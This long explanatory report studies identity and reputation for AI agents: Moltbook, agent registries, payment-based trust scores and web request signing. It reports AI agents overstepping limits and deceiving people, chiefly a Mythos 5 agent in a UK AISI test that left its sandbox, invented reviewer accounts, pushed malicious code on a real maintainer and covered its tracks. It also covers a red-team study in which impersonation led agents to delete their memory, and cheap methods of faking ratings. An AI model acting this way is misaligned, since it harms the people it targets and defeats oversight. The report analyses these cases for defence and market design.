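Part of this dispute comes from treating each post as the work of either a person or an agent. An owner writes a file that sets the agent's personality, Moltbook supplies a checklist of what to do at each visit, and the model produces the words. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, and all of them had given their agents guidance or source material. An agent that posts on a regular schedule can found a religion because its owner asked for one a week earlier. The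 timing of a post can at best show who chose when to post, so it can't separate the owner's wishes from the model's disposition.

### Scams and rules

10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the first 17 days, and labelled 18.28% of them harmful. Most of these were only manipulative in tone, a category that 10a Labs says may be too broad. The 1.48% labelled malicious is a more reliable figure, because a security specialist also reviewed those posts. One was a three-minute guide to becoming a citizen of "MoltGov". Following it installed software that stole the agent's keys and added its computer to a botnet. Another post offered free access to one of Anthropic's models through a server that could read everything the agent sent.

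Much of this activity came from very few accounts. The largest group of malicious posts, a trading-signal scam, came from two accounts. Tran cites an assessment of the first 72 hours that found 506 prompt injections (text written so that a model will treat it as an instruction). Researchers traced most of the injection activity they saw to one actor. Banning accounts might briefly prevent a lot of harm, but whoever ran them could register more within minutes.

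Zhang and colleagues found that 31.9% of attacks used plain persuasion and 3.7% used prompt injection. Attack posts scored six times higher than normal ones, but some attacks consisted of instructions to upvote, so the scores are not good evidence that agents liked the posts. Agents responded to attacks with philosophical discussion 17% of the time, defended themselves 7.5% of the time and complied 4.9%.

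Most of the agents' own attempts to organize the forum were short-lived. Zhang and colleagues report that agents set up economies and forms of government within five days, but nearly half of the topic boards became inactive within an hour of opening. Voting didn't work as moderation either. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments never received an upvote, and that the account with the most karma had written only four posts.

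Rules enforced by the site had much more effect. On 8 February, Moltbook capped what a new agent could do in its first 24 hours, and average first-day activity fell by 88%, from about 33 actions to 4. The cap worked without anyone knowing who owned the agents. After Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion in the main board, such posts there fell by 83%, although total posting fell too. Agents mostly ignored advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist. These are before-and-after comparisons on a fast-changing site, but the cap's effect is large and immediate enough to be believable.

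### A puzzle to keep people out

In February, Moltbook added a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to admit machines and exclude humans. An account that tries to post receives a short arithmetic problem written in words, with stray symbols mixed in. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that the account must remove the symbols, find the two numbers and the operation, and return the answer to two decimal places within five minutes. An account that fails ten times is suspended.

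10a Labs points out that a patient person can solve this puzzle by hand, and that anyone can paste it into a chatbot or write a script that does so. A harder puzzle wouldn't help, because a person with access to a model can pass any test that the model can pass. A correct answer shows at most that a language model was available when the post went up. A check for humans has the same weakness, because an agent can pass it if its owner steps in briefly, as owners do when they claim an agent.

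Zerhoudi and colleagues date the puzzle, which was designed to keep out people, to 25 February, when it entered Moltbook's instructions. 10a Labs dates it to early February, and some posts already had a verification status before the 25th. In the week after 25 February, daily posts rose by 160% and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The puzzle may not have caused these increases, because Moltbook loosened its advice on following other agents at the same time. Two thirds of the new posts were still waiting for verification, and the number that passed rose by only about a fifth, from roughly 7,300 to 8,700 a day, so the puzzle may have stopped many careless bots.

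At least one newer forum for agents, 1F916, does not try to find out who is behind its accounts. It recognises them only by their cryptographic keys, and its front page, quoted in Rheingold (2026), tells human visitors that nothing stops them from posting by hand.

### Verified agents under Meta

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 and said the team would join its Superintelligence Labs. On 6 June, the site reported 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839, or about 7%, were "human-verified". The label means only that a person has claimed the agent.

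The verified total is closer to the number of active accounts. Lai and colleagues found posts or comments from 181,585 agents up to 15 June, but only 30,076 of those agents ran on a regular schedule and had produced at least ten posts or comments. These figures are a better starting point for an operator or buyer judging the forum's size than the headline total, which mostly counts registrations.

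The link to X was still the way to find an owner after the sale. Lai and colleagues used it to recruit people for interviews in July and August. This worked when owners had a real profile and were willing to reply. An owner who wants to stay hidden can still use a blank X account to claim an agent.

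## What agents have done with invented identities

A false identity gives other users wrong information, for example that a trauma counsellor wrote a comment or that two code reviewers are unconnected, whereas an owner who uses a blank X account only withholds information. Sometimes a person invents the false identity and has a model write under it. In other cases the agent invents it, and its principal may not know it exists.

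### Invented people on Reddit

Users of the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. They award a "delta" to any comment that does, so researchers can use deltas to measure persuasion. A team from the University of Zurich opened 13 accounts there to post AI-generated comments, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. The accounts posted 1,783 comments over four months, The Decoder reports, and nobody on the forum had agreed to take part.

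Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes Reddit accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers opened and ran the accounts, so they were responsible for the deception whether they wrote a given persona or the model generated it.

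The team tried several ways of generating comments and ranked each against the forum's human users by the deltas it earned. In the preliminary results, comments from a generic prompt ranked in the 98th percentile, and comments adapted to the community ranked in the 88th. A model can reply before most people have read the post, but the ranking held after the team adjusted for how quickly the comments appeared. The accounts also collected more than 10,000 karma points.

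These figures are good evidence that the comments persuaded people, but they don't show how much the false identities contributed. A survivor's testimony, for example, probably carries extra weight in an argument about abuse. The experiment compared ways of writing comments. To measure the effect of the identities, it would also have needed to compare similar arguments with and without an invented life story.

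The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the topic's importance justified it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen and rejected the idea that deceiving people without their consent was low-risk. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that a university ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions are not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

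The forum's moderators opposed publication because they feared it would encourage similar experiments. The researchers decided not to publish, even though the ethics committee considered the data important. A preliminary write-up had already circulated, so anyone planning a similar campaign can read the main results, but other researchers have no full paper to examine.

Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that, according to the researchers' draft, users never raised concerns that the comments might come from an AI. The accounts became public only when the researchers disclosed them. Reddit then banned all the accounts and threatened legal action. Although the researchers had left their names off the draft, Reddit could still pursue their university, which would not have been possible with an operator who had no employer and no wish to publish.

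### People who posed as an agent's owner

People also use false identities against agents. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents their own email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. In February 2026, they invited twenty researchers to try to break the agents over two weeks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, and each had an owner whose instructions were supposed to take priority.

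In one test, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of the agent's owner. In a channel the owner already used, the agent noticed that the user ID was different and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same display name. There the agent accepted the name without checking the persistent user ID, which Discord had supplied in both channels, and followed instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings.

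Outsiders didn't always need a false name to get an agent to follow their instructions. Another researcher, who did not pretend to be the agent's owner, asked it to keep a secret and then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it proposed resetting its local email setup and asked for confirmation. The same researcher approved, and the agent went ahead and lost access to its mail. Verifying identities would not have prevented this, because the agent was not mistaken about who the researcher was and still gave them authority that belonged to the owner.

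Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, and did not try to measure how often. They ran their agents on OpenClaw but did not follow its advice against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels. People who run agents in an open market can't follow that advice, because their customers are strangers.

### A made-up name that hid the operator

MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh in February 2026, also ran on OpenClaw. Its name was invented, but it did not pretend to be human. It offered a minor speed improvement in response to an issue labelled as suitable for beginners. Willison (2026) noticed that its profile was full of the crustacean emoji that OpenClaw users favour.

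After Shambaugh rejected its contribution, the agent searched his past work for signs of hypocrisy and accused him of selfishness, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. In its post, the agent complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". Readers therefore knew that the post came from an agent, or someone posing as one, but the name concealed the person responsible.

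The operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human help. He said he had not ordered the post or read it before it appeared, and he apologised to Shambaugh, The Decoder reports.

Shambaugh thought that MJ Rathbun had most likely acted alone. *Agents of Chaos* gives some reason to be less sure, because Shapira and colleagues found that their OpenClaw agents rarely took the initiative, even when told to act autonomously, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions. But MJ Rathbun had different instructions and switched between several models, so the comparison is only weak evidence that it did not act alone.

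Closing the request ended the agent's attempt to contribute, but it did not affect the post, and only the operator could switch the agent off.

### False reviewers in a government test

The clearest case of an agent inventing identities by itself comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it asked agents running on seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of that model's 43 runs, and an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

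That agent had failed to solve the task within the test network. It began to treat an unrelated open-source project as a way in and proposed a change that contained harmful code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the change.

When another user publicly warned that the code was harmful, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look innocent. It then carried out a small Sybil attack, using a second account to post a favourable review and the first to thank the reviewer for the "independent verification". According to a summary of the agent's reasoning that Willison reproduces, it planned to wait a few minutes between the two posts so that they would not look coordinated. It also considered whitewashing, or starting again under a fresh identity. All of this happened in about a day and a half.

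The agent also left messages inviting other agents to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents working on the same challenge found the accounts and used them. An investigator who assumed that each account was one agent would have been wrong, because the original agent had posed as several people and later agents used the same accounts.

AISI attaches several caveats to the incident:

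- It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The public can't use the models in this configuration.
- In some runs, faulty instructions told the agent that the intended solution was off limits. This made an honest solution very hard or impossible, as Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports from Anthropic's analysis. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where the instructions were sound.
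- Nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet.
- AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, if it ever did. At one point it reasoned that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real", and yet it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

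The maintainer refused the code despite the invented reviewers. Through general-purpose monitoring, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and shut down every run within an hour. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

### Whether the model knew better

In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the harmful contribution and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or stopped and asked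 it about the plan.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 samples. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. An explicit prohibition therefore worked far better than facts from which the model could have inferred one. This is probably the investigation's most useful result for anyone deploying an agent, although 3 in 25 is still a high failure rate for an explicit order.

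When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. It cited the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human developers keep such files, and sometimes the date, 2026, though that was correct. An ordinary public profile did not prevent this mistake, because the model could treat each normal detail as staged.

The team also built 100 simulated security challenges to see whether other models would attack outsiders. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver harmful code to someone unconnected with the task, and the main reason the models gave when they did not try.

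| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

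At least one model invented identities more often than the attack rates in the table suggest. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs but tried to influence a human reviewer in only 6%. It ran out of working memory in about three quarters of its runs, so it might have tried to influence reviewers more often if it had had more memory.

The right-hand column matters to site operators because a model that stopped at an obstacle may continue if the obstacle is removed. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up after failing to open an email account and a GitHub account. Sign-up checks can stop some agents without identifying anyone, but they are not reliable, since the agent in the real incident got past GitHub's checks.

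Newer Anthropic models did much better, but they were also more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues are not confident that the improvement reflects better behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

AISI has given transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for review. METR does not appear to have published any findings as of early December 2026.

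### What the false identities were for

The Zurich accounts served the researchers' study, and the researcher who posed as an agent's owner was looking for security flaws. In both cases a person wanted the deception. AISI did not want its agent to deceive anyone, and the agent had no money or reputation of its own to increase. According to AISI, the agent was trying to complete its task. The false reviewers were useful because the task seemed to require the maintainer's approval, much as DeepMind's agents cheated to get proofs accepted.

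Järviniemi and colleagues go further and argue that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whichever conclusion let it continue. They point out that all the clearly invalid reasons they found supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and a model with sound reasons for saying so would need invalid ones only to argue that the maintainer was simulated.

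Their other evidence is more persuasive. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability can't explain them. It also claimed more often that the maintainer was simulated as the task went on, although it had learned nothing that supported this. The team suspects that training rewarded models for convenient conclusions, but describes its evidence as indirect because it lacked information about how the developers trained the models.

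Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute prefers a simpler account. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, where she warns that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, puts more weight on how agents from several developers keep choosing routes nobody authorised, even though the companies have large financial incentives to prevent it. The follow-up partly supports both views. The task and its permissive conditions clearly mattered, but so did the model's disposition, since rates ranged from 0% to 60% across models given the same simulated challenges.

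MJ Rathbun's motive is harder to establish. The agent may have attacked Shambaugh publicly to pressure him into accepting the code, which would make the attack another way of pursuing an assigned goal. It may also have been acting out the combative personality in its settings, or its operator may have wanted the post and lied about that.

If the task itself creates the incentive, a ban is just another obstacle, and the Mythos 5 agent had already thought of a way around it. Only the principal or the developer can change the task, the instructions or the model. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore argues that people who create agents and give them tasks must take responsibility for what the agents do.

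In all three cases, the people the agents dealt with did not trace the accounts to the person or organization running them. The Zurich team and AISI identified themselves, and MJ Rathbun's operator came forward without giving a name. AISI also worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted.

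## Auditing a reputation record that anyone can write to

A buyer that can't find out who runs an account can still look at how the account has treated others. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed ERC-8004, a public registry of AI agents, so that agents from different organisations could find and assess one another without having dealt before. The registry has run on the Ethereum blockchain since 29 January 2026. Anyone can register an agent or rate one, and nobody can delete an entry, so outsiders can audit the whole record.

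### What the registry can prove

The registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. It also stores ratings, each of which is a number that can carry labels, such as "uptime", and a link to evidence. A third part of the standard covers independent checks of agents' work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody had deployed it on the blockchains studied.

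Suppose the translation seller D holds number 4210. The registry proves that this is the same entry that earned D's ratings in March, but it doesn't show who owns D, because it lists the owner only as a wallet address. The entry is also a transferable token, so the owner can sell it, along with its ratings, to someone who has never translated anything. An auditor should check for a sale, which would leave a public trace. The registry also can't show whether D's three raters are three customers or D's owner using three wallets.

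The designers knew about this last problem. In a later draft of the standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, they required agents to authorise each rater in advance and warned that Sybil attacks could still inflate ratings. In the version now running, any wallet can rate any agent, except that an agent's registered owner and operators can't rate it themselves. D's owner can get around that rule by opening another wallet. The designers expected other services to identify trustworthy raters, but those services had not appeared by May 2026.

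Payments happen outside the registry, often through x402. An agent requests something from a website, and the site returns a price and the web's error code 402, "Payment Required". The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment. A third party called a facilitator checks the payment, submits it to a blockchain and covers the transaction fee. Most payments are in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, started x402, and in July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that a new foundation with 40 members, including Visa and Mastercard, had taken it over.

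### What the registry contained

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the registry's launch to 13 May 2026. They sorted the raters into linked groups by tracing who had funded their wallets.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
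| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Raters in linked groups | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from linked raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are empty or copied. More than half of those on Ethereum have no link to a file, and a single template describes 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain. The 3–15% in the table may be too high, because the paper's abstract calls these services live but the count includes any agent whose file lists a service, whether or not it works. *AgentValve* puts the number of registered agents at more than 550,000 by October 2026, but this evidence suggests that the total is a poor guide to how many are operating.

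A few wallets hold most of the entries on Ethereum and Base, but this isn't necessarily a sign of abuse. For example, the platform Nookplot received 6,975 entries on Base and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses.

### Can one rating move the score?

The registry has no official score. It offers a plain average of whichever ratings the reader selects, and a single rating can be almost any number, up to 1 followed by 38 zeros. To move an average of n ratings from m to a target t, an attacker needs one rating of

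(n + 1)·t − n·m

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. An attacker seldom needs such an extreme rating, because most agents have few ratings. One new rating is enough to move the typical agent's score above or below 90, the level Xiong and colleagues chose to represent a trusted seller. The costs in the table are the fee for one rating. On Base, that fee is 1/259 of the 70 cents that the median paid agent had received in payments the researchers could trace.

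Honest entries can distort the average too, because raters use different scales. Ratings labelled "review" on Ethereum mix scores out of 5 with scores out of 100, and several hundred entries on Base record an agent's revenue. Nine ratings of 50 and one revenue figure of 1,600 average to 205. This may be why, among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two chains were uncorrelated.

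An auditor should compare only ratings with the same label and scale, discard impossible values, count each rater once and take the median. This keeps a single rating from doing much damage to a well-reviewed agent, but it protects much less against someone with several wallets. Rated agents on Base have about four ratings on average, so five new wallets could control the median for about 1.4 cents in rating fees, plus the cost of setting up the wallets.

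### Is each rating tied to a payment?

At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with neither a claimed payment nor a link to a task. Raters may have bought something without attaching the evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also searched the payment records on Base. Only 6.2% of raters had ever sent the type of payment that x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that at least 94.9% of the ratings on Base had no x402 purchase behind them. That claim is slightly too strong, because a customer could pay from one wallet and rate from another. Customers could also have paid by other means or used a free service. But about 41% of the rated agents on Base had no link to a file describing what they did, so it is hard to see what anyone could have bought from them.

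A claimed payment is worth little until someone checks it. On Base, linked raters wrote 92.6% of the ratings that claimed proof of payment, exactly their share of the ratings with no evidence. An auditor should look up the transaction and confirm that:

- the rater's wallet sent the money
- the agent's registered wallet received it
- the payment came before the rating.

Some genuine purchases will fail this check. Of 669 ratings on Base that cited an x402 payment, 668 cited payments into the same escrow account, which holds a buyer's money until the job is done. These payments don't show which agent the money was for.

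Some fake purchases will also pass a payment check, because sellers can pay themselves from other wallets. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that an interested party can fake x402 payments almost for free, because the facilitator covers the fee and the blockchain doesn't show who controls a payment. Checking payments removes careless fakes, but the auditor must still trace where the raters got their money.

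### Do the raters share funding?

A new wallet usually can't do anything until someone sends it a little of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees. Xiong and colleagues used this to link raters:

1. Find the address that first sent currency to each rater's wallet.
2. Find who first funded that address, and so on back to a common source.
3. Group all raters whose funding leads back to the same source, including raters on different blockchains.
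4. Ignore sources that are smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), since many unrelated people may use the same one.

The method may link raters who are independent of each other. People often get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from one ordinary wallet. The rule excludes smart contracts, but the paper doesn't mention excluding exchanges. If these wallets stayed in, the method would have linked strangers who used the same exchange. A company that pays its users' first fees would cause the same problem. Xiong and colleagues had no list of raters known to be independent, so they couldn't measure how often the method linked strangers.

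The method also misses attackers who fund each wallet from a different exchange or use a smart contract to fund them, because they look like several people. Xiong and colleagues traced who had operated one such contract and found that a single operator had funded 80 wallets on Base. Each wallet gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never did anything again.

Raters' behaviour is much better evidence about their independence than shared funding alone. On Ethereum, nine raters with one funder wrote 90 ratings of just three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder's 20 raters wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings there. An auditor can use shared funding to identify groups of raters, then check whether their members rate the same agents, repeat the same scores or stop rating at the same time. The headline percentages are best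 read as the share of raters whose independence is in doubt.

### What remains without the linked raters?

The effect of removing linked raters depends on how many agents they had rated. On Ethereum they made up nearly three quarters of raters but had rated only about a quarter of the rated agents, so most agents kept their scores. On Base they had rated 96% of agents, and removing them left 86.8% with no ratings. A table in the body of the paper gives 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4% for the three blockchains, while the abstract and appendix give 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8%, but the overall pattern is the same.

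Some agents had ratings from both linked and unlinked raters, so Xiong and colleagues could compare their scores with and without the linked ratings. On Ethereum, the linked ratings had raised the typical score by 11 points, and by about 16 for agents that listed a service. This fits sellers buying praise. On BNB Smart Chain, however, the linked ratings had lowered the typical score by 9 points, and on Base they made almost no difference. The large group of 20 raters mostly gave scores of 70. Many of these ratings may have come from automated programs working through a list of agents to test the registry, make it look busy or publish their own assessments.

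An auditor therefore shouldn't treat linked ratings as proof that the seller arranged them. D can't stop a stranger's program from rating it, and if a market punished sellers for suspicious praise, a rival could buy such praise for D at a fraction of a cent per rating. Ignoring the ratings and treating D as a newcomer is fairer. Where the evidence of a link is weak, the auditor can count the whole group of raters as one, which is close to what Xiong and colleagues recommend for the registry.

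The audit didn't cover whether anyone had lost money by relying on these scores, and the public record can't show how many buyers consult the registry.

### Ratings that start from the buyer's own payments

A buyer can ignore all evidence that doesn't connect to someone it already deals with, rather than try to find every fake rater. *Anduin* does this with payments. It starts from the sellers a buyer has already paid, finds who else pays them, and then finds which other sellers those customers use.

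A seller's score is a maximum flow: the most water that could reach the seller if each payment were a pipe as wide as the amount paid. The water starts at the buyer, runs to the sellers the buyer has paid, then to those sellers' other customers, and finally to the sellers those customers have paid.

Suppose the buyer has paid a dictionary service $10. A stranger has paid the same dictionary service $4 and a translator called R $6. The payments linking the buyer to R are $10, $4 and $6, so R's score is 4, the smallest of the three.

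D's owner now creates a hundred fake buyers, and each pays D $50. The $5,000 ends up back with the owner. None of the fake buyers has paid the dictionary service, so no pipe connects them to the real buyer and no water reaches D. The owner can improve the score only by spending money at the dictionary service:

| What D's owner does | Money paid to the dictionary service | D's score | R's score |
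|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fake buyers pay only D | $0 | 0 | 4 |
| Each also pays the dictionary service 1 cent | $1 | 1 | 4 |
| Each pays it 5 cents instead | $5 | 5 | 4 |
| One fake buyer pays it $5 and the other 99 pay nothing | $5 | 5 | 4 |

The number of fake buyers doesn't affect D's score. All the water reaching D passes through the fake buyers' payments to the dictionary service, so the score can't exceed the total of those payments. It also can't exceed 10, because all the water first passes through the buyer's own $10 payment. A simpler rule that counted shared customers would fail here, because a hundred fake buyers paying one cent each would give D 100 shared customers to R's one, for a dollar plus fees.

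The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't own any seller the buyer has already paid. If D's owner also runs the dictionary service, the owner gets the $5 back. In a market where a typical purchase costs a cent, an attacker could plausibly run a cheap, honest service for a while to become a seller the buyer has paid. The proof also treats money spent at the dictionary service as lost, although the fake buyers do get dictionary lookups for it. An owner who needed those lookups anyway would pay nothing extra. Finally, a seller with a real record of payments from many genuine customers can still decide to cheat them.

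### How well it worked

*Anduin* tested the idea on 66 million x402 payments made on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments totaled only $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. The paper used 90 days of data to rank sellers for 813 buyers and checked whether each buyer next tried the top-ranked seller. It then calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to put a fake seller at or near the top of all 813 lists.

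| Ranking method | Next seller ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Basic maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Amplified maximum flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The basic version predicts poorly because it gives many sellers the same score. Once several sellers are connected to the buyer through large enough payments, the buyer's own payments limit all their scores to the same amount. The amplified version gives more weight to the buyer's payments to a familiar seller when several of that seller's customers have also paid the candidate. An attacker's score still can't exceed what it spends at sellers the buyer knows.

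Amplified flow therefore predicts purchases no better than counting shared customers does, but it costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The $8,259 is 20% of everything the 813 buyers had spent, or about $10 per buyer. But an attacker can choose its targets. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and taking first place on its list would cost $291. If that buyer trusted the top seller with a $1,000 job, the attack would be profitable. The operator still has to compare the gain from cheating with the cost of cheating, as with a deposit.

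A correct prediction also shows only that the buyer tried the seller, not that the seller did good work. Some buyers may not be real customers. The team removed payments from an account to itself, but this misses payments between wallets with the same owner. Only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day window bought anything in the following month, so the 813 are an unusually active group.

The researchers did the work at Circle, the payments company that issues USDC and is a member of the foundation that runs x402. Circle has an interest in showing that payment records are enough to make such a market safe. That interest doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid, but it might have influenced the choice of rivals and measures, so an independent test would be useful.

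### Limiting what a buyer can lose

*AgentValve* uses the same mathematics to decide whether a payment may go ahead. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to others. A payment needs enough unused trust along the routes from buyer to seller, and the system reserves that amount until the buyer reports on the result. A bad report uses up the reserved trust, while a good report releases it and adds a direct link worth the value of the payment.

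If honest agents have extended two links worth $10 each to a group of accounts that one attacker controls, they can have at most $20 at risk with that group at any moment. The attacker can't raise this limit by adding thousands of accounts and having them trust one another without limit. The $20 limit held in simulations with up to 10,000 fake accounts. Under two ordinary rating rules, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of accounts.

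The limit applies only at any given moment, so losses over time can exceed it. If a buyer doesn't notice a bad translation before the reporting deadline, the system releases the trust and the seller can cheat again. A malicious buyer can also tie up other people's trust by making payments without reporting on them.

The system may restrict honest buyers while the market is small. On a network of 1,055 accounts derived from real Ethereum transactions, it allowed only half of the payments tested, even with the loosest settings. For 44% of payments, the network didn't contain enough trust under any settings. Nearly all payments went through on larger and denser artificial networks. Approving a simple payment on Ethereum costs between 4 and 21 cents, which is too much for a one-cent purchase.

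### What honest newcomers pay

Both systems protect buyers by treating unconnected sellers as worthless, which penalizes honest newcomers along with fake sellers. Under *Anduin*, a new seller has no score until someone who shares a supplier with the buyer has paid it. A new buyer gets no seller ratings until it has bought something, and *Anduin* suggests that it start from a list of sellers that someone else has vetted. The test left out sellers with fewer than two customers, so it doesn't show how many good newcomers the ranking would have hidden.

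*AgentValve* has a new seller pay a non-refundable fee to receive the same amount of trust from one of several accounts that the system assumes to be honest. The seller must therefore give up $10 before buyers will risk $10 with it. This is Friedman and Resnick's entry fee in another form. Somebody also has to choose the accounts assumed to be honest and decide how much trust they can give, so the market still relies partly on a central authority.

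A newcomer to a market that uses *Anduin* could offer a discount to a well-connected buyer. It could also use its own wallets to pay popular sellers and then itself, as an attacker would. To avoid this, an operator could reserve small jobs for unrated sellers, which would let them earn their first connections while limiting how much a cheat could steal. But an attacker could register many new sellers to collect those jobs, and the operator would again need a way to tell whether they had the same owner.

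## Choosing what identity to require of an agent

To tell whether two newcomers have the same owner, a market operator has to ask for evidence of identity. The requirement can be as light as a signature on a web request or as heavy as a face scan by a government ministry, but a heavier one doesn't always give the operator more information. The table shows what an operator can learn from each main option.

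| Requirement | Same account as before? | Different party from the others? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web requests | Yes, while the agent keeps its web address | No | Whoever controls the address |
| Anonymous credential | No | Only if the issuer gives each party just one | The market learns only who issued it |
| Card payment | Depends on the scheme | No | The bank knows |
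| Company registered for agents | Yes | Partly, because owners are public | Named owners, usually up to what the company holds |
| China's agent-identity layer | Yes, for each agent | No | Only a legal authority can find out |

### Signing web requests

Bots send about 57% of web requests, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. Sites often recognise a bot by the name it gives, which anyone can copy, or by its internet address, which may belong to a cloud company with many customers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a more reliable method, known as Web Bot Auth:

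1. The company running the agent creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request and includes that web address.
3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can keep the key for later requests.
4. The site applies its rules to the web address, for example by limiting how many requests it accepts.

The company can change its keys without losing its record, because the site tracks the web address. A signature is good evidence of who sent the agent if the site already knows the company behind the address, but it is very little evidence if someone bought the domain yesterday. Meunier and Major stress that a valid signature doesn't establish who operates an agent or whether the agent is honest.

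It also rarely identifies the principal. One company may run agents for thousands of customers, and the draft advises against tying a key to an individual. A site that blocks the address because of one bad customer therefore blocks the others too. The protocol also isn't designed to prevent whitewashing, so an operator can abandon one address and set up another.

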